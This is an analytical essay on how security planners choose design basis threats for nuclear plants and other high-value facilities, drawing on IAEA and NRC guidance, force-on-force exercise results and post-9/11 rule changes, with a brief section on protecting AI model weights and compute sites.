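# Choosing which attacks to plan for at high-value facilities, and the influence of recent attacks on that choice

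## Why planners must choose a few attacks to plan for

Security planners at a high-value facility, such as a nuclear plant, power substation, bank vault or data centre, decide which attacks its staff should be ready to defeat, then pay for the guards, barriers, alarms and procedures needed to defeat them. They work from threat scenarios, each of which describes one attack: who attacks, with what means, by what route, against what target, and for what purpose. Planners usually work out only a handful of scenarios in detail. Most of the money goes toward defending against those few, so an attack that nobody wrote down may meet very little resistance.

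### One building and a fixed budget

A hypothetical small gold refinery has one brick building, a vault, a furnace that the whole operation depends on, and $1 million for new security. Its manager can think of four attacks. Someone could drive a lorry full of explosives up to the wall, burglars could cut through the roof, an employee could carry gold out a few grams at a time, or someone could break into the firm's computers and issue a false delivery order. If a proper defence against each attack costs $400,000, the manager can afford only two. Splitting the money evenly would pay for five-eighths of each defence, but a driver who had scouted the site could go around vehicle barriers that covered only five-eighths of the frontage.

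Planners would have to choose which attacks to plan for even with a bigger budget, because nobody can tell whether a barrier is good enough until they have specified the attacker. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, argues in *Physical Protection*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that it makes no sense to ask whether a device is secure without adding against whom and in what environment. He notes that a man with a sledgehammer can get through a cavity brick wall in less than a minute. The typical bank vault is certified to resist attack for ten minutes, yet a fire crew with an abrasive wheel can open it in two. If guards need eight minutes to reach the vault after an alarm, it will hold long enough against the burglar the certifiers had in mind, but not against one with the fire crew's tools. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) points out in its handbook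 on physical protection that delay helps the response only after the attack has been detected.

A usable scenario has to be specific. Planners who follow the IAEA's guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), set out the attacker's likely route, the time needed to get past each barrier, and the chance that sensors will detect the attacker.

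Planners also have to decide how capable an attacker to assume. Anderson borrows four imaginary criminals from a US Army expert. Derek is a 19-year-old addict looking for something to sell. Charlie is a burglar with seven convictions. Bruno steals art and may have inside help from a cleaner. Abdurrahman leads a dozen militants with infantry weapons and wants plutonium. A corner shop would waste money preparing for Abdurrahman, but Anderson says the designer of a nuclear power station would be imprudent to assume that no attacker will be more capable than Charlie.

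Governments make this choice for nuclear sites by setting a design basis threat, the official description of the adversary that a facility must be able to defeat. The state takes responsibility for stronger adversaries or accepts the risk. Governments derive the design basis threat from a threat assessment, an analysis of which adversaries exist, what they want and what they can do. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Introduction to Vulnerability Assessments* presents the design basis threat partly as a way to put reasonable limits on effort. Managers of other facilities may have no such document, but they make the same choice. Mary Lynn Garcia observes in *Threat Definition*, a chapter of her textbook on physical protection, that people assume something about their adversaries whenever they allocate a security budget.

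Planners must judge how many scenarios are enough. A complete account of the threats to one target would cover every mode of attack, but *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a monograph from the US research organisation RAND, suggests that a limited number of representative types may be enough. A short list leaves some attacks out, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that scenarios based on current knowledge leave planners exposed to attacks nobody has seen before. It also says that long lists of speculative attacks could disrupt planning, because each entry adds more assumptions. Planners therefore want a small selection of plausible attacks, meaning those that an adversary has both the means and a reason to make, whether or not they have happened before.

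### Thieves, saboteurs and insiders

Theft and sabotage call for different defences, even inside one building. A thief has to get in, take the gold and get out, so guards who arrive late may still catch him at the gate. A saboteur has finished once he breaks the furnace, and he may not need to enter at all. The IAEA tells planners to consider attacks from a distance, with drones, missiles or directed-energy weapons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore keeps two design basis threats. According to its *Threat Assessment* page, one describes an adversary who intends radiological sabotage and the other an adversary who wants material for a nuclear weapon. Stealing information differs from both because the thief makes a copy, possibly from another country, and the owner, who still has the original, may notice nothing.

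An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it or is made to. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory trainers list managers, guards, contractors, inspectors, visitors and past employees as possible insiders. They divide an insider's opportunity into access, knowledge and authority. An insider can use any of these to get past a defence that would stop an outsider. Vehicle barriers don't stop an employee from carrying gold out of a refinery in his shoe, so the refinery needs searches at the door or a rule that nobody enters the vault alone. An insider may need access only to the paperwork. Anderson imagines a firm that spends $10 million protecting a vault with $100 million of diamonds in it, then loses the diamonds when a courier collects them from reception on a false delivery order.

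### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The employee with the gold in his shoe is fairly likely and would cost the firm little. The lorry bomb is very unlikely and could ruin it. To compare the two, planners need to keep likelihood and consequence apart and then combine them, and the common formula for doing so is:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In RAND's definitions, threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. Threat requires both intent and capability, so a group with only one of them poses no threat. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack does damage, given that someone makes it. A hotel is more vulnerable to a car bomb than a fortified base, even if both are equally likely to be attacked with one. Consequence is the expected amount of damage, in deaths, injuries or money, given that the attack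 succeeds. An attack on a chemical store close to a city's centre of population has a larger consequence than an attack on a similar store farther away. Multiplying the three factors gives an expected loss per year.

Suppose the refinery's manager puts the yearly chance of a lorry bomb at 1 in 2,000, the chance that it does serious damage at 0.8, and the damage at $50 million. The risk is $20,000 a year. Employee theft carries the same risk if the yearly chance of an attempt is 1 in 5, the chance of success is 0.5, and the loss is $200,000. If the estimated chance of a lorry bomb is wrong by a factor of ten, the true chance could be 1 in 200, which would make the bomb by far the refinery's largest problem, or 1 in 20,000, in which case the manager can reasonably leave it off the list.

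An error of that size is easy to make. Engineers can test a wall, and they have good models of what explosives do to buildings, though their estimates are also rough. Planners have nothing comparable to test when they estimate threat, which RAND calls probably the greatest source of uncertainty in the calculation. Experts disagree about what known groups want and can do, and some groups may be almost unknown.

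One reason is that serious attacks are rare, so a site's own history is weak evidence of how likely one is. If a site has a true yearly chance of attack of 1 in 50, the probability that it goes thirty years without one is about 0.55 (0.98 to the thirtieth power). If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the probability is about 0.99. Thirty years without an attack therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one, although the two figures differ a hundredfold. The IAEA also warns against taking the absence of a challenge as proof that a site's security has deterred attackers.

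Intelligence only partly fills the gap. The National Research Council committee found that reports rarely give the attacker, target, technique and timing together, so analysts have to combine fragments. *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes the usual attack probability as either an analyst's best guess or the output of a formula that hides further assumptions. Some officials have chosen to rely less on the number. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, halved the weight of threat in some of its grant programmes, from 0.20 to 0.10.

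The other reason is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to defences by picking the target or method that is least protected. The refinery's vehicle barriers may therefore lower the chance of a lorry bomb and raise the chance of a burglary through the roof. This is called substitution. The US Department of Homeland Security prefers the term "threat shifting", and its risk lexicon (DHS 2010) covers attackers who delay, pick another target, bring more resources or change their plan. Because threat depends partly on what the defender has built, the National Research Council committee accepted the three factors as a framework but rejected simply multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk.

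### Learning from an attack, and overreacting to it

Planners have little information to go on, so they look at precedents, which are past attacks used as evidence of what may happen next. A precedent can be good evidence because it may show that a group has a capability nobody knew it had, or that a defence thought to be sound fails.

Availability bias, by contrast, is the tendency to judge an event more likely because examples of it come easily to mind. How easily they come to mind depends on more than how often such events happen. In 1995 a bomb at a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. That same year, about 600 people died in Chicago during five days of unseasonable heat. The National Research Council committee remarked that many Americans can say where they were when they heard about the bomb, but few even recall the heat deaths. Remembering the bomb better leads to error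 only when someone treats the strength of the memory as a measure of the danger. The bias can also make an attack with no famous example seem less likely than it is.

A planner who changes the plan just after an attack might be doing either of these things. Bayesian updating, which both the committee and *Danger Zone* recommend when data are scarce, offers a way to tell which. The planner states a belief and how firmly they hold it before the evidence arrives, then revises it by the amount that probability theory allows.

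In the lorry bomb example, the manager's estimate of 1 in 2,000 could come from a belief that such a bomb hits one of the country's 200 refineries every ten years. Suppose the manager holds this belief as firmly as if someone had watched for twenty years and counted two attacks. If a bomb goes off at another refinery the next year, the count becomes three attacks in twenty-one years, or one every seven years. The estimate for the manager's own refinery then rises to 1 in 1,400, an increase of about 43 per cent. Raising it to 1 in 200 would go much further than the evidence supports.

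But suppose the original belief was little more than a hunch, equivalent to having seen 0.2 attacks in two years. The same bomb then brings the count to 1.2 attacks in three years, and the manager's figure should rise fourfold, to 1 in 500. A large reaction can be right if planners knew little beforehand, or if the attack shows that the old record no longer applies, for instance because the attackers have found a cheap new method or announced a campaign.

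Planners show bias after an attack if they change their plans more than the evidence warrants, so a change alone does not prove bias. Judging whether they did so requires knowing what they believed before the attack, which often nobody wrote down. The National Research Council committee urged the Department of Homeland Security to document the assumptions behind its experts' probabilities and to track how accurate they proved.

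### AI compute sites and model weights

The owners of large AI systems now face the refinery manager's problem with far more at stake. An AI compute site is a data centre that holds the specialised chips used to train or run large AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A rival company or a foreign state might steal weights to get a system that was expensive to train, or to run it without the developer's safeguards. A government trying to slow an enemy down, an extortionist, or an opponent of AI might instead want to wreck the site. Anderson wrote, well before such sites existed, that people designing computer-room defences tended to have someone like Bruno in mind. Planning for an art thief helped by a friendly cleaner would prepare a site poorly for a foreign intelligence service, and even less well for an air force.

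Planners who protect a high-value facility, such as a reactor or a substation, have to answer three questions. How should they choose the few scenarios they will prepare for? Do recent attacks distort that choice? How can they find the worst plausible attack when it may never have happened?

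## How official guidance turns intelligence into a list of attacks

Nuclear regulators have the most detailed official procedure for choosing which attacks to prepare for. The IAEA's 2021 guide sets it out. The guide does not bind governments, but many base their own rules on the agency's guidance. A government first works out who might attack nuclear sites anywhere in the country, then issues a design basis threat. After that, each site writes down specific attacks.

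Take Saltmarsh, an invented power station with one reactor, on an estuary in a country where nobody has ever attacked a nuclear site.

### Collecting the evidence

The intelligence service, police, customs, armed forces and station operators pool what they know. The IAEA asks for information on recent and historical attacks on nuclear sites, and on threats to other infrastructure that might serve as analogues. Saltmarsh's country has only analogues:

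| Group | Most serious recorded attack | Attackers | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separatists | Raid on an army depot | 6 | Automatic rifles, 10 kg of explosive |
| Robbery gang | Theft from a cash depot | 5 | Rifles, cutting tools, a guard bribed to switch off an alarm |
| Foreign militants | Assault on a hotel abroad | 12 | Automatic rifles, grenades |
| Smugglers | Gunfight with customs officers | 4 | Pistols, fast boats |
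| Protesters | Break-in at a coal-fired power station | 40 | Bolt cutters, a camera drone |
| A hostile neighbour's air force | Bombing of a fuel depot | – | Guided missiles |

Past events have the most influence at this stage. The IAEA lists twenty traits for assessors to record about each adversary, from funding to willingness to die, including what the group has already shown it can do. But it also asks them to consider credible capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. An assessor might therefore write that the separatists could fit explosives to a drone. No attack in the table supports that entry, so it rests on the assessor's opinion of how hard the job would be.

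Officials then screen the groups, dropping any that could not cause an unacceptable release of radiation or would not want to. They must not drop a group because the station's existing defences would stop it. If they did, the operator could later remove those defences, arguing that the official threat no longer required them. The IAEA urges caution before dropping a highly capable group just because it seems to lack a motive. At Saltmarsh, officials drop the protesters and smugglers because they judge that neither could wreck the reactor's cooling. They keep the robbers, who have never shown any interest in reactors, because somebody could hire them. The officials record their reasons so that they can restore a group if new information changes their assessment.

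### Building a composite attacker

Next the officials merge similar groups into a few types of adversary. The IAEA warns against simply adding up the most extreme traits of different groups, because the combination must be realistic. For example, twelve militants with the smugglers' boats, the robbers' bribed guard and the separatists' explosives would not resemble any group in the table.

US training material is more restrictive. According to *Development Process to Identify Potential Design Basis Threat* (2015), slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, the composite adversary should represent "the bulk of the data" and not the worst case. Suppose the separatists, robbers and militants have made nine recorded attacks between them, eight with four to six attackers and one with twelve. A planner following Sandia would put about six attackers in the composite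 adversary. The IAEA's wording would permit twelve, since twelve people did attack together with those weapons.

Sandia's rule therefore leaves out the one event that best shows how bad an attack can get. Planning for the worst case also has a drawback. The worst attack on record can only be replaced by a worse one, so a single extraordinary attack, perhaps one that depended on luck, could set the standard for decades.

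According to the slides, planners may have to extrapolate from the data, but there is no rule for how far. Planners can include the explosive drone in Saltmarsh's composite only by extrapolating, since nobody has used one. Sandia's planners also filter recorded events by whether they are relevant to the targets and whether data exist on the attackers' capabilities. This is sensible, but it makes planners more likely to include groups that have already attacked someone than groups that have kept their abilities hidden.

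One part of this step does reduce the influence of past attacks. Trainers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tell planners to turn specific characteristics into generic ones. From the separatists' raid, planners then keep a small team with automatic rifles and explosives, and can leave out that the team came through a depot gate at night.

### Adjusting for policy and place

Officials may raise the figures that come out of the composite to allow for doubtful intelligence, to keep the defences useful as threats grow, or to cover something they know little or nothing about. They may also weigh costs against benefits, which the IAEA expects to lower the assumed capabilities.

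Saltmarsh's ministry raises the number of attackers from six to eight because it distrusts its reports on the separatists. It keeps the explosive drone on the list as a precaution. Police also think the separatists could fill a lorry with a tonne of explosive, but protecting the reactor against a bomb that size would mean moving the coast road, so the ministry lists 250 kg. Neither the eight attackers nor the 250 kg comes from a past attack. Someone who sees only the finished document cannot tell which numbers came from the intelligence service and which came from the treasury.

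Planners then have to adapt the description to the site, which takes some skill. The IAEA mentions location, design features, operating practices and local threats as factors to consider. Planners at Saltmarsh add boats, because the smugglers have shown they are easy to get, and leave out tunnelling because the ground floods. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) reports that congressional auditors found officials at US military nuclear sites reluctant to remove any threat from the national list. The officials had little guidance and no training as intelligence analysts, and the auditors thought their assessments might overstate the threat.

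The responsible authority issues the design basis threat after other agencies have commented. The IAEA's model form has one column for armed attackers, another for unarmed ones, and blanks for their number, weapons, explosives, routes, computer skills and so on. Saltmarsh's armed column describes eight people willing to die, with automatic rifles and 10 kg of explosive. They may come by road or boat and use a small drone and a 250 kg lorry bomb. One employee will switch off an alarm for them but will not fight.

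Governments keep such details secret. *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (Varnado, 2011) summarises the public outline of the US design basis threat, which includes several teams attacking through different entrances, help from insiders, land and water vehicles, vehicle bombs and cyberattack. The detailed characteristics are classified, so it is hard for outsiders to check how well officials follow any of these steps.

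### Writing the attacks

The operator, in cooperation with the regulator, now writes the first descriptions of possible attacks on Saltmarsh. The IAEA asks for scenarios that cover all credible combinations of the listed traits, including insiders working with outsiders and cyberattacks combined with physical ones.

Suppose the attackers can come by road, by boat or both, with or without the insider, the lorry bomb and the drone, and can target the cooling pumps, the control room or the spent fuel pool. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible attacks, not counting the choice of entrance. Planners therefore have to select again. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities* (2019) divides the work into four steps: identify sets of scenarios, develop them in detail, review them and select the final ones, and measure how well the defence does against those.

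In one of Saltmarsh's final scenarios, the attackers land by boat and go for the pumps. They need seven minutes: half a minute to cut the fence, two minutes to cross the yard, a minute and a half to break down the pump-house door and three minutes to set their charges. If an alarm on the fence goes off, enough guards to stop them arrive within five minutes. But if the insider has switched that alarm off, the first warning comes when the attackers start on the door, four and a half minutes before they finish, and the guards arrive half a minute late. A door that held for four minutes instead of one and a half would give the guards seven minutes again.

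Past attacks help planners least here, because nobody has attacked a reactor from this estuary and the delay times come from tests of doors and fences. Planners may borrow a tactic from an earlier attack, but they found the gap at Saltmarsh by knowing the building and asking what one dishonest employee could do.

### Reopening the list after an attack

The IAEA suggests a review about every 12 to 18 months. An event can justify an earlier one if it significantly changes either the actual level of the threat or the perception of it. The event can happen in any country and need not involve nuclear material. A frightening attack can therefore prompt an early review even if officials learn nothing from it about what attackers can do.

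A review need not lead to a revision. Officials are supposed to follow the same procedure as in the original assessment, so they can decide that a shocking event adds little. But they have no rule for how far one event should change the numbers. If eight militants attacked a foreign power station with explosive drones, Saltmarsh's ministry would have to use its own judgement to decide whether to plan for one drone or twenty.

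The IAEA recommends preparing alert levels in advance, each with its own extra measures, for cases where waiting for a review would be dangerous. Saltmarsh could then post more guards at the waterfront for a month without rewriting its design basis threat.

### Attacks left to the state

The neighbour's air force could wreck Saltmarsh and may have a reason to, but it is left out of the design basis threat because no private guard force could stop it. The IAEA lets each government decide where the government's responsibility begins, and expects it to coordinate its plan for stronger attackers with the operator's plan. The operator may still have to help, for instance by limiting the damage.

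At Saltmarsh the line also excludes attacks involving more than eight people or more than 250 kilograms of explosive. If the nearest soldiers are fifty minutes away and the attackers need seven minutes, leaving the twelve militants to the army amounts to accepting the risk.

US regulations have made a similar distinction since 1967. Operators of nuclear plants do not have to defend against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. Kirkham and Kuperman trace the rule to fears that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also leaves defense against attacks by aircraft to the government, reasoning that private guards cannot possess fighter aircraft or surface-to-air missiles.

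The design basis threat divides responsibility for stopping attacks between the operator and the state according to what guards can stop, so it is a poor guide to which attacks are most likely. An attack beyond the design basis can still be quite likely. *Congress must demand that Washington reduce military vulnerabilities* (Roxey and Sokolski, 2026) lists three incidents between March and May 2026. A projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the operating reactor at Bushehr, in Iran, during US and Israeli strikes. Another strike there killed a member of the plant's security staff. A drone launched from Iraq then set fire to a generator at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates.

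### Testing the defence with mock attacks

A written scenario lets a regulator test whether the defence works. In the United States, a trained team stages a mock attack on each nuclear power plant under agreed rules, in an exercise the NRC calls "force-on-force". In 2025, NRC inspectors prepared for these exercises by touring the plant, studying its plans and playing through attacks on a mock-up. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from US special operations troops.

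According to the NRC, the operator had about two weeks to object that a scenario was unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. The attacking team rehearsed during that time. In the exercise, guards and attackers fought with laser equipment and simulated explosives while a second shift of guards protected the actual plant.

The attackers tried to "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If they destroyed the whole set, the defence had failed and the NRC called the exercise ineffective. If they destroyed only part of it before the guards stopped them, the result was marginal.

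The latest figures, for 2025, appear in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Inspectors carried out 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility, with 33 completed exercises:

| Result | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |

Bad weather cancelled two more exercises, and a lapse in government funding cancelled another. Between 2018 and 2025, the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

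Two failures in 33 exercises is about 6 per cent. If every exercise had the same chance of failure, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 per cent. Real attackers would not tell guards which week they were coming, so the failure rate in a real attack may be higher. Pauses and simulated explosions can also distort an exercise in either direction. The NRC says the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in security plans, and they have led it to advise operators on how guards can avoid shooting one another.

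A mock attack tests the defence against a listed scenario, but not whether the list is right. If Saltmarsh's guards beat eight attackers who come by boat, the ministry learns that they can stop such an attack, but not whether eight was the right number to plan for. The operator's right to object to anything beyond the design basis threat keeps the exercise fair, but it also prevents exercises from exposing mistakes in the list.

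The NRC is now changing the programme in ways that may narrow the test further. In February 2026 its staff described plans for an industry-developed scoring method that would cap how many features of the design basis threat one exercise can use. They also planned to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, defends the cap as a way to concentrate on the most probable features and avoid overly complex scenarios, but concedes that people may conclude the exercises no longer test the full threat. They would have some reason to, because the cap would exclude attacks that combine several unlikely features.

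*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that in April the commissioners gave operators a larger part in writing scenarios and decided to treat results as lessons about weaknesses to correct. After the current inspection cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will watch one exercise that the operator runs. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argues in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that operators will make the attacks more realistic because they know their plants better. He also thinks dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective" will end a win-or-lose mentality and encourage both sides to learn.

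Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disagrees. In Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report, he compares the future exercises to a professional wrestling match staged by a plant's own managers and staff. He also says the change will make it harder to meet Congress's requirement to prevent conflicts of interest. The NRC replies that such conflicts matter much less when an exercise is for training and nobody passes or fails.

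Groom is probably right that operators know more about their doors and corridors than visiting inspectors do. But a manager who helps write the attack scenario has a reason to avoid the door that worries him most. During the current cycle, the NRC's power to choose the target and approve the scenario only partly removes that reason. King also notes that the yearly report to Congress will need a new format, because the NRC will no longer formally judge outcomes. The report may then no longer include a count of failures like the one for 2025.

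### The case for the method, and the Texas critique

Supporters of the design basis threat argue that it gives every operator in a class the same description of the attacker, so a plant cannot save money by assuming a weaker one than other plants do. They also say it gives inspectors something definite to test and limits costs. The IAEA adds that a performance-based rule lets each site choose how to defeat the attacker instead of having to install prescribed measures, such as a standard fence.

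Kirkham and Kuperman, of the University of Texas, accept several of these advantages but argue that the NRC sets the threat below what is credible in order to spare operators the cost. NRC intelligence staff had proposed that plants prepare for rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre sniper rifles, both common among armed groups. The commission dropped both weapons after hearing from the industry. It also reduced the size of the vehicle bomb after operators said defending against the original size was not reasonable or practical.

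The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replied that reactor containments already withstand rocket-propelled grenades. Kirkham and Kuperman answer that attackers could use the grenades to fight their way in. They also ask why the industry would object to planning for a weapon that plants could already defeat. Their evidence shows that cost influenced the result, though not by how much. The IAEA's own procedure allows cost to be a factor, but US law is stricter, since the NRC is not supposed to consider it when deciding what protection is adequate. The stronger objection is that the adjusted figure replaces the assessed one, so outsiders cannot see how large the reduction was.

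The number of attackers to plan for is also disputed, and both sides cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which nineteen hijackers took part. The NRC reportedly assumed five or six attackers afterwards. Critics want plants to prepare for all nineteen, or at least for a squad of 12 to 14. The Nuclear Energy Institute counts the hijackings as four separate attacks by small teams. Whether the right number is nearer five or nineteen depends on whether a similar group would send all its teams to one place, which the 2001 attacks cannot show. Kirkham and Kuperman think it imprudent to assume that terrorists would send fewer people than they could. Yet their own survey of proven capabilities consists of five famous attacks between 2000 and 2008, so they also rely on recent attacks.

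Another objection, which Kirkham and Kuperman report, is that a design basis threat ignores substitution, where attackers respond to a defense by changing their plan. It does so because the likelihood of each attack is a fixed input from history or expert opinion. The method does allow some substitution, since scenario writers and mock attackers are supposed to look for the weakest point. The team at Saltmarsh can switch from the road to the boat when it sees a new vehicle barrier, but it cannot switch to a larger bomb or another site, because the list does not allow either.

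Kirkham and Kuperman do not think that game theory, which models attacker and defender as players responding to each other, would necessarily do better. Governments would have to estimate how much each terrorist group values each target, and the models usually assume that attackers know the defences. But al Qaeda's planners, who considered a nuclear plant for the 2001 attacks, dropped the idea partly because they wrongly believed the airspace around such plants was restricted.

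The most damaging charge is that the government often fails to defend against the attacks it has excused operators from defending against. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, cited Department of Energy timelines in which a police tactical team needed an hour and a half to two hours to arrive and fully engage attackers. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that trained attackers inside a plant could do enough damage within minutes to cause a core meltdown. The NRC answers that the military and other agencies protect plants from air attack, and that operators must already have plans for large fires and explosions. It has also required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of an airliner crash, which it calls an additional safety margin. Kirkham and Kuperman see that requirement as an admission that the threat is credible for existing reactors too. Their argument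 about credibility is persuasive, but rebuilding an existing reactor costs far more than changing the design of a new one.

They recommend a single threat description for every US nuclear site, public or private, where an attack could be catastrophic. The NRC could still divide it into a smaller threat for the operator to defeat and a larger one for government forces. At Saltmarsh, the ministry would have to include all twelve militants in the description, make the station responsible for defeating eight of them, and show that soldiers could arrive in time to deal with the other four.

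## How security rules changed after notable attacks

The official procedure has no rule for how much one attack should change a threat description, but the dates of past revisions give some evidence of what regulators do. If precedent strongly influences them, their revisions should come soon after famous attacks, and the new requirements should resemble what the attackers did. American nuclear plants have the longest public record of such revisions, and the NRC has let congressional auditors examine the details it keeps secret.

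### A hypothetical attacker

The NRC has had a design basis threat in its regulations since 1979. Burnett (1988) explains in *Why a Design Basis Threat?* that the agency wanted consistent protection against sabotage at every plant but knew of no credible threat to design it against. Staff therefore created a hypothetical attacker by studying the historical record and consulting experts on terrorism, crime and physical security.

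Planners can use comparable crimes to prepare for attacks that have not happened, because a robbery crew has some of the same problems as a team of saboteurs. It must recruit people who will keep quiet, get past guards and alarms, and carry its tools in. RAND researchers studied large burglaries and terrorist assaults for this reason, as stand-ins for nuclear crimes that had not occurred. Planners can learn how many people usually take part in such crimes and what they bring, but much less about who would want to wreck a reactor.

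Burnett adds that the NRC wanted attacker characteristics that would produce the desired level of protection when engineers designed against them. So to some extent, the agency decided how well it wanted to guard its plants and then described an attacker to match.

### Vehicle bombs

On 7 February 1993 a man without explosives drove a car through a gate at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and into the turbine building. Nineteen days later terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added vehicle bombs to the threat description after both incidents, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

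Together, the two events made a reasonable case for adding vehicle bombs to the list. The intruder showed that a car could get into a plant, and the bombers showed that people in the United States would build such a weapon. But neither fact was much of a surprise. A lorry bomb had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut ten years earlier, and the NRC had not added vehicle bombs then. Perhaps it gave too little weight to a distant attack, or perhaps it thought a country in civil war was a poor guide to the risk in the United States. The addition soon looked sound, because in 1995 the Oklahoma City bombers used a lorry carrying the equivalent of 4,800 pounds of TNT.

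### The revision after 11 September

The NRC revised the threat description again in April 2003 to include more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb. Staff had begun developing their method, a formal screening procedure, in 1999, before the September 11 attacks.

GAO describes how staff screened the capabilities that terrorists had demonstrated, such as weapons and tactics. They first removed any that were already on the list or that a foreign army would be more likely to use. For the rest, they considered what kind of group had used the capability, how often, and whether in a stable country or one at war. They also considered how easily attackers could buy it, why attackers had chosen it, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. GAO's example of a less secure target is the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in 2002.

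These questions keep planners from assuming that a battlefield attack would work the same way at a domestic plant. But they all concern what attackers have already done, so planners who rely on them will underrate an untried method, even an easy one. Staff recommended leaving out attackers who enter a plant by air because they found no significant use of that tactic against a fixed site. There had been at least one case, in 1987, when a Palestinian gunman flew a hang glider into Israel and killed six soldiers at an army camp. In 2023, Hamas gunmen crossed the Israeli border on powered paragliders. A single case was weak evidence in 2003, so the staff's recommendation was defensible, but it would have been more useful to ask how hard the method would be than how often attackers had used it.

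Staff based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells worldwide, choosing a figure within the range of most known cells. They considered a larger number but rejected it because they thought a bigger cell was more likely to be detected before it could strike. They also thought that several cells like those of 11 September would not necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO they had no information that contradicted this, but they stressed how uncertain the size of an attack was and how little intelligence they had on threats to nuclear plants.

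The detection argument is good because it rests on how plots fail as well as on what past plotters did, but it doesn't rule out large teams. Suppose each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away, a figure invented for illustration. A team of six then stays secret with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. The probability falls to about 54 per cent for twelve people and 38 per cent for nineteen.

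In 2005 Congress pressed the NRC to go further, telling it to consider twelve factors when revising the threat description, the first of which was the events of 11 September. A campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had already petitioned for a threat description that covered the capabilities shown that day, plus a margin of safety. It also wanted plants to build "beamhenges", its name for shields against airliners.

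The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called the September 11 attacks central to its work on the final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007). Under the rule, the threat that facilities must plan for includes cyberattack and attackers who are more willing to kill and die and who could come in several groups through several entrances. The commissioners refused to assume nineteen attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The government's terrorism report for 2001 had counted four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted one act by four teams. The NRC says it considered both views as part of a statistical analysis.

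They also continued to leave defense against aircraft to the government, on the ground that tighter security at airports and airlines was the best protection. The use of aircraft, the best-remembered feature of 11 September, therefore stayed off the list of attacks to plan for, while they added less vivid features that armed guards could counter. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply prepare for the last attack.

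### Recommendations the industry opposed

The commissioners' removal of two weapons and the smaller vehicle bomb are part of a longer story that GAO pieced together from drafts, voting records and interviews. In January 2003 the NRC's threat assessment staff sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments. They took comments while they were still analysing intelligence, and gave the commissioners a final draft in April. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to three parts of it:

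| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | Staff's final advice | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely at that size; police would probably detect it; some sites lacked the land for barriers | Cut to the size the industry proposed | Accepted the smaller bomb |
| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1–7 million per site, then up to $2 million a year | Dropped several, kept others | Dropped two more |
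| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, then $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but said that vetting and monitoring employees could make one less likely |

The industry estimated that defending the 65 US nuclear power sites at the time against the one weapon for which it gave a cost would have taken between $65 million and $455 million initially and up to $130 million a year afterwards. By its estimate, extra staff to deal with a violent insider would have cost $325 million a year. The industry had an obvious reason to estimate high, but these sums are large compared with the roughly $1.2 billion it reported spending on all security improvements since September 2001.

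NRC staff cited precedent for scaling back their proposals. They wrote that vehicle bombs of the original size were rare and that terrorists had seldom used the deleted weapons, even though some were widely available. NRC officials told GAO that they had changed their minds because of further analysis of the intelligence and of how reasonable the defences would be, not because of the industry's objections. GAO found no proof to the contrary, though it said the process created the appearance of industry influence. It also noted that staff made changes the industry wanted when the intelligence had not changed, which makes cost the more likely explanation for at least some of them.

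The commissioners themselves removed two weapons from the staff's proposal. Staff had reported that one had turned up in caches in the United States, and that the other was easy to get and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner considered both to be weapons of an enemy of the United States, and plants are not required to defend against such an enemy. Another accepted that an attack with them had become more possible, but wanted staff to find out whether private guards could reasonably be expected to face it. A commissioner who voted to keep both weapons told GAO that he supported including one of them partly because he thought defending against it was affordable. The commissioners also reduced the weight of equipment and explosives that each attacker was assumed to be able to carry. Staff had set that weight by balancing load against speed, and three commissioners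 thought the figure needed more study.

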